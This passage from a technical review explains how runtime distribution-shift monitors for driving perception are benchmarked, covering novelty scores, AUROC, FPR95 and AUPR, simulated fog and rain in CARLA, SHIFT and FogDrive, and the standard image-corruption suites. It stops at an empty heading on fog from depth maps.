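# Benchmark protocols for runtime shift monitors in driving perception

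## What a shift monitor is and how a benchmark scores it

A runtime shift monitor is software that runs alongside a vehicle's perception system and raises an alarm when the camera or lidar input no longer looks like the data the system learned from. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.) Perception systems rely on neural networks trained on a finite collection of recorded scenes. These networks return an answer for any input, even a blizzard when every training image showed a dry road in daylight. A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer can be trusted. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and it predicted a digit with 91% confidence.

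Researchers compare monitors on benchmarks that mix normal frames with shifted ones and measure how well each monitor's scores separate the two groups. A frame is one camera image or one lidar sweep.

### From a frame to an alarm

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The perception network performs the understand stage. It turns a raw frame into output a planner can use, such as boxes around cars and pedestrians (object detection), a class for every pixel (semantic segmentation) or a distance for every pixel (depth estimation).

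The network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, applies a simple function and passes the new list on. The most common function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given frame are its activations. Early layers mostly carry detail such as edges, texture and brightness, while late layers carry something closer to an interpretation of the scene. The layers that turn the frame into features are the backbone, and a smaller "head" on top turns those features into boxes or labels.

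The monitor reads activations and condenses them into one number, the novelty score. In an image network a layer's output is usually a stack of grids, one grid per feature, so a common first step is to average each grid. That leaves a vector f(x) for the frame x. The simplest score compares this vector with the average over the n training frames:

μ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ), and s(x) = ‖f(x) − μ‖

Suppose a layer yields only two numbers per frame and the training mean is (2, 1). A frame with features (2, 3) lies at distance 2 from the mean, and a frame with features (5, 5) lies at distance 5. With a threshold of 4.5, only the second frame sets off the alarm.

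Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested a similar score that uses the cosine of the angle between the frame's features and the mean instead of the distance. Each frame is compared with one mean vector rather than with every training frame, so the computation per frame doesn't grow with the training set. Their score is high for familiar images, so negating it gives a novelty score.

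Distance from the mean has two weaknesses. The first is that it treats all features alike, although a small departure in a feature that rarely varies should count for more than a large one in a feature that varies widely. The Mahalanobis distance, √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)), corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the training features. The second weakness is that there is only one mean. If the training data contain city streets and motorways, the mean may fall between the two clusters, where no real frame lies. Keser and colleagues therefore also tried models of the full density of the training features, such as mixtures of several Gaussians.

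How the car should respond to an alarm is a separate design problem. Hodge and colleagues list requesting human help and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance as responses. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found that the usual responses are to hand control back to the driver or to brake hard. A handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway, so false alarms create safety risks of their own.

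### The 2018 activation-pattern monitor and its successors

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) described an early monitor of this type for driving in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. It records only whether each neuron in a late layer is on (above zero) or off. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored, for each class, the on/off pattern of every image the network had classified correctly. During driving, the monitor warns if the new input's pattern differs in more than γ neurons from every pattern stored for the predicted class. In effect, the novelty score is the Hamming distance (the number of neurons that differ) to the nearest of these stored patterns, and γ is the threshold.

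Their results depended heavily on that threshold. On a traffic-sign network, with a monitor for the stop sign only, γ = 0 produced warnings on 32.92% of validation images, although the network misclassified just 3.27%. At γ = 3, warnings fell to 4.58%, and 54.54% of the images that triggered one were misclassified. Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to a network that picks out the car ahead for a highway pilot, but gave figures only for traffic signs and handwritten digits. All those figures come from ordinary validation images. The researchers expected a burst of unseen patterns to reveal a shift in the data, but did not test this on a shifted set.

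The idea remains in use. *TRIM* (2026) applies activation statistics to lidar-based 3D object detection, with missed objects as its target.

Surveys now classify monitors by where they attach to the network. Ferreira and colleagues separate internal mechanisms, where the network learns to estimate its own uncertainty, from external ones that engineers can add afterwards. They divide the external ones by whether they use the input, the internal activations, the output, or another sensor. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) covers only external monitors and uses the same categories, except for the one based on other sensors. Eight of the sixteen monitors in its table of methods have results on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs), which suggests that the driving evidence is thin.

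*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies runtime monitors by purpose. In this scheme, operational-domain monitors check whether conditions such as weather and speed are those the designers specified. Out-of-distribution monitors reject inputs that deviate from the training data, and out-of-model-scope monitors look for inputs on which the monitored network will fail. A shift monitor is an out-of-distribution monitor. The same algorithm can often also serve as an out-of-model-scope monitor, since the two differ mainly in what the tester counts as a correct alarm.

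### Five choices behind every score

Anyone who builds a benchmark for shift monitors has to settle five things. One of the tests that Keser and colleagues describe, on street scenes from German and neighbouring cities, settles them like this:

| Choice | Setting in the fog test of Keser and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Network whose features the monitor reads | A large pre-trained image model |
| Data the monitor is fitted on | Cityscapes training images |
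| In-distribution (ID) set | Cityscapes validation images |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) set | Foggy Cityscapes |
| Metrics | AUROC, AUPR, FPR95 |

The monitor usually reads the perception network itself, so that its score reflects what that network has and has not learned. Keser and colleagues argue that access to internal layers is impractical in automated driving, so their monitor reads a separate general-purpose model instead, which makes it independent of the perception network.

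The fitting data are normally the perception network's training frames, but testers can leave some out. Cheng and colleagues kept only correctly classified images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that monitors work better when the fitting data exclude examples the network got wrong.

The ID set contains the test frames labeled normal, which the monitor should accept. Testers usually take it from the held-out part of the dataset that supplied the training frames, so it tends to share their cameras, places and seasons. This makes its frames about the easiest normal frames a tester could choose for the monitor to accept.

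The OOD set contains the frames labeled as shifted, which the monitor should flag. In driving benchmarks, these frames come mainly from simulated weather, artificial corruptions of real frames, or a different driving dataset. Keser and colleagues also used real road hazards filmed in conditions that match Cityscapes, and Cityscapes images with objects inserted by a generative model.

A benchmark has to declare which images are in-distribution and which are OOD, because no natural line separates the two sets. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier that was right on 93.7% of its test images and brightened those images step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. Whether the OOD set begins at factor 2 is a judgment call, and a monitor that raises no alarm there may be doing what the driver would want. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution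 Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) graded general photographs into eight levels of shift in content and eight in style. For most detectors, AUROC was nearly 40% higher at the largest shift in content than at the smallest. The detectors were the same at every level, so a score means little without knowing roughly how far the OOD set is from the in-distribution set.

Guérin and colleagues go further and argue that testers should drop the ID and OOD labels and count a monitor as right when it rejects the network's errors, since a network can handle a shifted frame correctly and fail on an ordinary one. In their experiments on standard image datasets, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and OOD comparisons did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. This is a serious objection to using OOD scores as evidence of safety, but shifted test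 sets are still useful. Ferreira and colleagues agree that monitors should be judged on catching errors, but they still want every plausible threat in the test data because a monitor may catch errors well under one kind of shift and badly under another.

### Covariate shift, semantic shift and a car under snow

Covariate shift is a change in how scenes look, such as from fog, night or a dirty lens, while the kinds of object in them stay the same. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, the input distribution p(x) changes but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), does not. Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object absent from the training data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives a driving example of each. For a network trained in sunshine, snowy weather is a covariate shift, and a deer is a semantic shift if deer were not among the training classes.

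The two kinds of shift can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. They also call for different responses, because a network may well still recognise cars at dusk, though less reliably, but it cannot correctly classify an object for which it has no label.

The definitions are hard to apply to a car under snow. It is still a car, so the shift is covariate. But as snow hides the windows, the wheels and finally the outline, the car becomes a white mound that even a person would hesitate to name. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduced 2,100 real snow photographs and graded them into four levels of difficulty by how much of each object the snow covers, which at least makes this gradual change visible.

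Researchers also disagree about what a monitor should do with such a frame. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts a familiar class in unfamiliar conditions as in-distribution, so an alarm on the snowy car is a mistake. A benchmark that uses a snow set as its OOD data counts the same alarm as a success. Ferreira and colleagues use the terms differently, calling a new class "novelty" and reserving "semantic shift" for known classes with odd attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes for a detector trained in summer. Their definition would plausibly include the snowy car as well. It is worth checking how two papers define "semantic shift" before comparing them.

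### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD frame gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID frame. Ties count half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of OOD frames flagged against the share of ID frames flagged as the threshold moves.

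If five ID frames have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five OOD frames have scores of 3.5, 5, 7, 8 and 9, there are 25 ways to pair an ID frame with an OOD frame. The OOD frame at 3.5 outscores three ID frames, the one at 5 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five. The OOD frame therefore has the higher score in 22 pairs, so AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

A car needs a threshold to act on the monitor's scores, and AUROC doesn't specify one. At a threshold of 4.5, the monitor flags one of the five normal frames (the one scoring 6) and four of the five shifted frames (all but the one scoring 3.5). With a camera running at ten frames a second, that rate produces two false alarms every second of normal driving, unless a later processing step smooths them out.

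FPR95 is the share of OOD frames wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID frames, so lower is better. With only five ID frames, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 6. The monitor then wrongly accepts the OOD frames at 3.5 and 5, which gives an FPR95 of 0.4. That is a mediocre result for a monitor that looks good by AUROC.

Papers use the name FPR95 for two quantities, depending on which class they call positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as positive, so a false positive is a shifted input that the monitor accepted. This is the definition given above, which Keser and colleagues also use. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that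 raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the shifted ones.

In the example, both versions happen to give 0.4, but they differ if the weakest OOD score is lowered from 3.5 to 0.5. The ID-positive version stays at 0.4 because two OOD frames still go undetected. The OOD-positive version rises to 1.0 because a threshold low enough to catch the frame at 0.5 also flags every normal frame. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies that cite one another switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

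AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which class is treated as positive and on the proportion of OOD frames. With OOD as positive, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD frames flagged. Averaging the precision at each OOD frame gives an AUPR of about 0.90 for the ten original frames. Repeating each ID score ten times makes normal frames ten times as common. AUROC stays at 0.88, but AUPR drops to about 0.70, and precision at the threshold of 4.5 falls from 80% to 29%.

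A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR score is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In one test by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the same detector had an AUPR of 88% with ID as positive and 98% with OOD as positive, compared with 24% and 76% for random guessing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD example for every five ID examples in all their tests. Ferreira and colleagues count a correctly rejected input as a true positive and list TPR@95TNR, the share of invalid inputs the monitor rejects when it accepts 95% of valid ones. On the same ID and OOD sets, TPR@95TNR equals one minus the ID-positive FPR95.

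## Simulated weather as the shifted set

In a driving simulator, a tester can film the same street with the same traffic in sunshine and then in fog. This isn't possible on real roads, because the traffic and the light have changed by the time the fog arrives. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders towns, traffic and the output of a car's cameras and lidar.

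### Rendering the same drive twice

The tester chooses a town and a route, fills the streets with cars and pedestrians, and records where each of them goes. The simulator renders this drive in clear weather, and those frames form the ID set. The tester then replays the recording with different weather settings to produce the OOD set. Other clear-weather drives supply the data for training the perception network and fitting the monitor.

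The weather in CARLA has fourteen parameters, among them cloudiness, fog density, wetness and the height of the sun. By default the sun stands 75 degrees above the horizon and there is no fog. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, used these parameters to produce matching images in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. Their aim was to train perception networks for bad weather, but the procedure is the one a monitor test needs. They read the position of every vehicle and pedestrian from CARLA's log file and replayed the scene under each condition. They drew eleven of the weather parameters at random from fixed ranges and held the other three, which control how the air scatters light, constant throughout. These are some of the ranges:

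| Parameter | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog density | 0–0.1 | 20–40 | 0–7 | 5–15 |
| Fog distance (where the fog begins) | 300–1000 | 7–20 | 6–10 | 3–100 |
| Cloudiness | 0–30 | 10–60 | 30–90 | 0–40 |
| Precipitation | 0–0.1 | 0–7 | 60–100 | 0–0.1 |
| Wetness | 0–10 | 60–100 | 0–40 | 0–60 |
| Sun altitude (degrees) | 30–90 | 30–90 | 30–90 | −90 to −45 |

The fog frames tend to have more cloud and much wetter surfaces than the clear ones, and the night frames contain some fog too. Shapiro and colleagues also drew the sun's compass direction from the full circle for every condition, so shadows can fall differently in two frames with identical traffic. This variety is useful in training data, but in a monitor test it prevents a tester from telling whether fog, wet asphalt or a moved shadow caused an alarm. To attribute the alarm to fog, the tester has to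 hold the other thirteen parameters constant, or at least those unrelated to fog.

Inspecting the rendered frames can also reveal whether the requested weather was applied. According to a comment in CARLA's source code, the sky in the Unreal Engine 5 version needs an explicit refresh. Without it, the sun and fog stay as they were saved with the map, whatever weather the user requests. A tester who missed this would label clear frames as fog, and even a good monitor would score an AUROC of about 0.5.

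CARLA has no built-in snow, so Shapiro and colleagues had to produce snowy images with a generative image model. A benchmark that relies on CARLA's own weather therefore cannot include driving in snow.

### What paired frames add

Paired frames show the same scene under two conditions, which helps separate the effect of the condition from the effect of scene content. ACDC, a dataset of real driving images, supplies clear-weather references for its fog, night, rain and snow images, but the traffic in them is different. When Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on all of ACDC's conditions, its average precision was 53.0% in fog and only 32.3% in clear weather, because the clear images contained more small and difficult objects.

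If the clear frames come mostly from busy streets and the foggy ones from empty roads, a monitor that responds only to traffic density will get an excellent AUROC for fog detection. With paired frames, the tester can subtract each scene's clear score from its foggy score, which cancels the effect of the street.

Suppose a monitor gives three street scenes novelty scores of 1, 4 and 7 in clear weather and 2, 5 and 8 in fog. Fog raises the score by exactly 1 in every scene, yet the foggy frame scores higher in only six of the nine possible pairs of a foggy and a clear frame, so the AUROC is 0.67. Scores vary more between streets than between clear weather and fog, so no single threshold separates the two sets. AUROC alone would not distinguish this monitor from one that barely responds to fog, although the two need different remedies. For this monitor, it would make sense to correct the score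 for the type of street.

Pairing doesn't make the frames independent. A simulator that saves ten frames a second produces long runs of near-identical images, so the frame count overstates the amount of evidence. Shapiro and colleagues kept only one frame every 20 seconds, and 15 per scenario, to reduce this redundancy. For denser recordings, resampling whole scenes rather than single frames gives a sensible error bar.

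### SHIFT and FogDrive

Two public datasets made with CARLA show how a dataset's design limits what a tester can measure. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,850 driving sequences, with about 2.5 million labeled frames from five cameras and a lidar. Conditions stay fixed within 4,250 of the sequences. These cover all combinations of weather, time of day and traffic density evenly, so fog is no more common on crowded roads than on quiet ones. However, each sequence starts from its own random state, so the foggy frames have no clear-weather counterparts showing the same scene. The fixed sequences suit an ordinary AUROC test, where differences between scenes average out over many drives.

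In the other 600 sequences, conditions change during the drive from day to night, or from clear weather to rain, fog or overcast, and back. Most last 20 seconds, 80 last 200 seconds, and 20 last about 33 minutes. Sun and colleagues used them to study networks that adapt while driving, but they would also suit tests of monitors. A tester could find the severity at which the alarm first sounds and check whether it stops when the weather clears, neither of which AUROC measures. The speed of the change also matters. In a 20-second sequence the fog reaches full strength within ten seconds, so a monitor that averages its score over several seconds to suppress false alarms would react late.

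*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) provides the pairs that SHIFT lacks. Every scene comes in a clear version and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The dataset, published in July 2026, has 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, half by day and half by night, with 132,996 frames in all.

Panwar and colleagues did not use CARLA's own fog. They rendered each scene once in clear weather and then computed the fog from the exact distance of every pixel, which CARLA provides. The formula for the camera image is

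I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

J(x) is the clear color of pixel x, d(x) is its distance, A is the light the fog scatters into the camera, and β sets the fog's density. t is the share of the original light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air, which equals ln(20)/β. In the densest fog, β is 0.06 per metre, visibility is 50 metres, and a car 20 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast. In the lightest fog, β is 0.018 per metre and the same car keeps 70%.

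Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so its returns weaken by a factor of exp(−2αR) at range R, where α is the lidar counterpart of β. Where the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the simulation replaces the point with a nearer one. The simulation leaves radar unchanged because radar's wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is far longer than the width of a fog droplet.

This construction gives a tester a physically meaningful severity scale and a clear version of every foggy frame. However, the formula uses a single value, A, for scattered light, which suits daylight better than a night street, where each lamp and headlight makes its own glow. The dataset also has no labeled pedestrians, and 21% of the front-camera frames contain no labeled vehicle. A monitor can still score the frames without labeled vehicles, but they are of little use for checking whether its alarms coincide with missed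 cars.

Exact labels are one of the main advantages of simulation, but FogDrive's labels include vehicles hidden by fog. All four versions of a scene have the same labels, which cover vehicles up to 100 metres away. At 90 metres in the densest fog, a car retains less than half a percent of its contrast. Missing this car counts as a detection error, although no camera could have shown it. Anyone who uses FogDrive to test whether a monitor predicts detection errors should decide beforehand whether to count such cars.

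### Two monitor studies from 2021

In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) used CARLA to test a shift monitor on a network that estimates obstacle distance for an emergency braking system. Their example of covariate shift is a network trained on daylight images and used at night.

The monitor uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. The network should make larger errors on images unlike its training data. Cai and colleagues give more weight to errors in the parts of the image that influence the distance estimate, since a badly rebuilt cloud should not trigger the brakes.

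The next step turns the error into a p-value, the share of held-out normal frames with an error at least as large. For each camera frame the monitor generates several reconstructions, computes a p-value for each and combines them in a quantity called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε · pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. A run of small p-values therefore makes M grow quickly, while ordinary frames keep it low. The monitor raises an alarm when M stays high. Cai and colleagues report that the monitor detected several types of shift with few false alarms and ran fast enough to keep up with the camera. The whole braking system exists only in the simulator, so the result supports the method but does not show how it behaves with a real camera.

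*Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Hell, Hinz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the choice of score matters a great deal. The study compared three detectors on driving camera data while recording the error of a depth-estimation network. The baseline score was the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. The second, likelihood regret, measures how much more probable an image becomes after the autoencoder adjusts to that image alone. The third, SSD, learns features without labels and measures how far a frame's features lie from those of the training data.

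Reconstruction error failed to separate normal from shifted data in some scenarios. Likelihood regret and SSD did fairly well, and Hell and colleagues found that both correlated strongly with the depth network's error. Cai and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may struggle with fine detail even in a normal image. Fog removes fine detail, so a foggy frame could be easier to rebuild than a clear one and get a lower novelty score, which would explain why reconstruction error is weak in fog.

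A strong correlation with error is more useful to a safety engineer than a high AUROC, but the correlation depends on the mix of frames. If one group of frames is clear and easy and another is foggy and hard, any score that separates the groups will correlate with error, though it may not identify the dangerous frames within the fog. Evaluators can check for this by testing several fog densities and computing the correlation separately at each one.

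### What a setting stands for

Simulated weather can serve as evidence about real roads only if the simulator's settings correspond to real conditions. CARLA's source code restricts cloudiness, precipitation and the amount of water on the ground to a scale from 0 to 100, with no physical unit. Another simulator, monoDrive, has a documented fog density range of 0.0 to 0.05. API value of 0.05 would fall within the range that Shapiro and colleagues used for clear weather. Even within CARLA, "fog" covers a wide range of densities. SHIFT uses 30 for light fog and 90 for heavy fog, while Shapiro and colleagues stopped at 40.

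Fog is easier to compare across benchmarks because visibility in metres offers a common scale. Foggy Cityscapes, the OOD set in the test by Keser and colleagues, has versions with visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Its densest fog is close to the lightest in FogDrive, so a monitor's results on the two sets cover almost separate ranges of visibility.

Rain has no such simple scale, even when the water is real. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied test tracks where nozzles spray water over a car's sensors. They cite measurements from a German facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced average rainfall of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. They also describe an experiment elsewhere in which the number of lidar points returned from a target fell as the rain grew heavier, but recovered somewhat at the highest setting.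 This was probably because the operators had changed the nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops.

Xia and colleagues then measured one facility's "drizzle" setting at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At each point they recorded the intensity R and compared the size and speed of the drops with real rain of similar intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from Zhengzhou. The comparison gives a realism score w. The equivalent rainfall for a path under the nozzles is a weighted average:

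R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose one point has a rainfall of 6 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.6, and another has 12 millimetres per hour and 0.2. The equivalent rainfall is 7.5 millimetres per hour, below the plain average of 9, because the more realistic point has more weight.

Equivalent rainfall ranged from 5.5 to 13.2 millimetres per hour across six parallel paths under the same drizzle setting. The path with the most rain had the least realistic drops. On the path with the most realistic drops, lidar returned far more points from a dummy than from the same dummy in real rain. A path can therefore match real rain in drop shape but not in sensor response, and Xia and colleagues use both when they recommend a path.

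These results concern sprinklers and don't measure how well any simulator renders rain, but they show what a convincing check would involve. A precipitation setting of 60 in CARLA isn't defined in millimetres per hour, so someone would first have to estimate the rainfall rate it represents, then compare a network's response to the simulated rain with its response to real rain of that intensity.

Sun and colleagues made a partial check of the second kind. They trained the same types of network on SHIFT and on BDD100K, a large set of real driving images with weather labels, and concluded that accuracy declined in compatible ways and that the ranking of methods carried over. The datasets agreed less on calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For a standard segmentation network, calibration error rose from 3.3% in clear daytime to 64.3% in rain on SHIFT,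 but fell slightly on BDD100K, from 9.6% to 7.7%. The results at night were much closer, at 64.7% on SHIFT and 48.6% on BDD100K.

Two other ways of estimating confidence gave similar errors in simulated and real rain, so the disagreement doesn't affect every method. But a monitor that relies on the network's ordinary confidence could behave very differently in SHIFT's rain and in real rain. Simulated night looks like a safer proxy than simulated rain.

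### Changing one factor or several

Real conditions rarely change one at a time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measures how well driving networks perform when one, two or three factors differ from their training data. The tests used VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from recordings of real drives. The networks turned camera images directly into steering and throttle, and they drove in closed loop, so each steering command affected the next image. A small error can then grow into a crash, as it can on the road.

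On average, a change from rural to urban scenes reduced driving performance by 31.2%, and a change from day to night reduced it by 31.0%. Both changes together reduced it by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. Moderate rain reduced it by only 6.9%. At the other extreme, a change from spring to summer combined with a change from day to night reduced it by 81.0%.

Part of the last figure, 81%, may reflect a network that was already weak rather than an especially harmful combination. When a shift starts in spring, the network was trained in spring, and the spring-trained network was the weakest of the three that Mallak and Maalouf compared in their study of training conditions.

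Results for a single network avoid this problem. One of Mallak and Maalouf's networks, trained on rural summer days, succeeded on 92.1% of its drives at night, 60.6% in the city by day, and 84.8% in the city at night. They suggest that city lights may restore the edges that darkness hides.

So the number of changed factors does not measure severity. These experiments tested driving and had no monitor, but they are directly relevant to choosing OOD frames. A monitor might reasonably give the city at night a higher novelty score than the city by day, because the night scenes differ from the training data in two ways. That would count as good behavior on an OOD benchmark, even though this network drove better in the city at night. A test that changes only one factor at a time would never reveal this mismatch. SHIFT covers combinations of factors evenly, so researchers can test both single and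 combined changes on existing frames.

### Rendering as a shift of its own

Every frame from a game engine also differs from a photograph in ways unrelated to weather. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) trained a depth network on KITTI, a dataset of real German streets, and gave it images from Virtual KITTI, a rendered counterpart. The depth estimates were badly wrong, and Hornauer and colleagues treat the rendered images as an OOD set in their own right.

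A similar gap appeared when Shapiro and colleagues added CARLA images to real training images for an object detector. With the raw renderings, average precision on real test images was 29.9%. Simple edits that added fog, rain, snow or darkness to real photographs gave 32.5%. The renderings became useful only after a second network learned from them how to change the weather in real photographs, which raised average precision to 33.0%. CARLA has since moved to a newer version of its graphics engine, which Shapiro and colleagues expected to look more realistic.

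A more realistic look may not be enough, though. Panwar and colleagues found that two standard measures of image similarity poorly predicted how much a defogging network would help a detector. A simulated frame can score as very similar to a real one on such measures and still affect a perception network differently.

Real clear frames and rendered foggy frames make a bad pair of sets for testing a monitor, because the monitor could reach a perfect AUROC by detecting the graphics engine rather than the fog. Adding rendered clear frames as a third set exposes this, since a monitor that responds to fog should score them well below the rendered foggy ones. Most testers avoid the problem by rendering both sets and training the perception network on rendered images too. Weather is then the main difference between the sets, but no real car would use the network under test.

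## Artificial corruptions added to real frames

Adding fog to a photograph, instead of rendering the whole street, keeps the rest of the frame real. The photograph can come from an actual car's camera on a real road, and the test can use that car's own perception network. Testers also do not have to wait for bad weather, and labeled recordings of it are scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has only 101 images (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool took 51 of them around Zurich with a phone and collected the other 50 from the web (*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, 2017).

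### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Driving benchmarks borrow their standard corruption suite from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote it for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and sorted its 15 corruptions into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
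| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption is a short program that takes a clean image and a severity from 1 to 5. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, with larger numbers at higher severities. Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. Fifteen corruptions at five severities give 75 corrupted versions of each image, and the original labels still apply.

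The programs also vary the corruption where they can, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. This is a drawback in video. If a tester corrupts each frame of a drive separately, the fog changes abruptly between frames, and a monitor that compares successive frames could detect those changes.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the programs to images of any size and applied them to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The full suite yields 37,500 frames, but they show only 500 street scenes. A standard object detector scored an average precision of 36.4% on the clean images and 12.2% on average over the corrupted ones. The same type of detector kept about half of its precision on corrupted general photographs. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

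Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. In a monitor test, the clean frames have to be resized and saved the same way, or the monitor may distinguish clean from corrupted frames by their compression. *Revealing Inherent and Counterintuitive Sensitivities of Out-Of-Distribution Detection Methods* (2024), from Johannes Kepler University Linz, treats unknown preprocessing artifacts as a weakness of existing datasets and introduces software that generates annotated test images.

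### Why many studies use severity 3

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran segmentation networks on the corrupted Cityscapes images at severity 3 only. Following earlier work on object detection, they considered severity 1 too weak for the task and severity 5 too strong. A corruption that barely affects any network, or that makes them all fail, cannot separate robust networks from fragile ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which applies the suite to general photographs, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object.

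This is a good reason when the purpose is to rank perception networks. Someone testing a monitor also wants to know the severity at which it begins to raise the alarm, and a test at a single severity cannot show that. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports results at all five severities for a monitor tested on general photographs with mixed corruptions. AUROC was 0.97 at severity 5 and above 0.88 at severity 1. Normalizing flows, which model the density of the training features, stayed below 0.70 even at severity 5. Testing only at severity 5 would have shown the gap between the two methods, but not how well the better one detects mild corruption.

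Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues compared how much each corruption changes pixel values with how much it harms a detector, and found no simple relationship. If anything, detectors performed slightly better on the corruptions that changed pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels but greatly reduces detection performance. A monitor whose score tracks the size of the pixel change would therefore tend to give its highest scores to fairly harmless frames.

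Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for the uneven difficulty by dividing a network's errors on each corruption, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, an older network. One later network scored 66% for fog, meaning it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet on the same foggy images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) lists the signal-to-noise ratio of each noise corruption for the same purpose. Monitor tests could similarly plot AUROC against the perception network's loss of accuracy instead of against severity.

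*DRIVE-C* (2026) has 12 corruptions chosen for driving, each at five severities, and a baseline model whose image-quality scores should worsen as severity increases. The scores tracked severity well for underexposure and motion blur, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73, but stayed nearly flat for sensor noise, JPEG compression, defocus blur and snow.

Stronger corruption can make a monitor worse at predicting danger. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested driving models that produce both a trajectory and an explanation in words, and used the difference between the explanations for a clean frame and its corrupted copy as a warning sign. Under mild noise, this method caught 78.7% of unsafe events and raised false alarms on 4.1% of safe ones. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3% and raised false alarms on 27.1%. The explanations stayed fluent even when the trajectories failed. The method also needs the clean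 frame, which a car on the road does not have, and the study does not claim that it could run in a vehicle.

### Fog from a depth map

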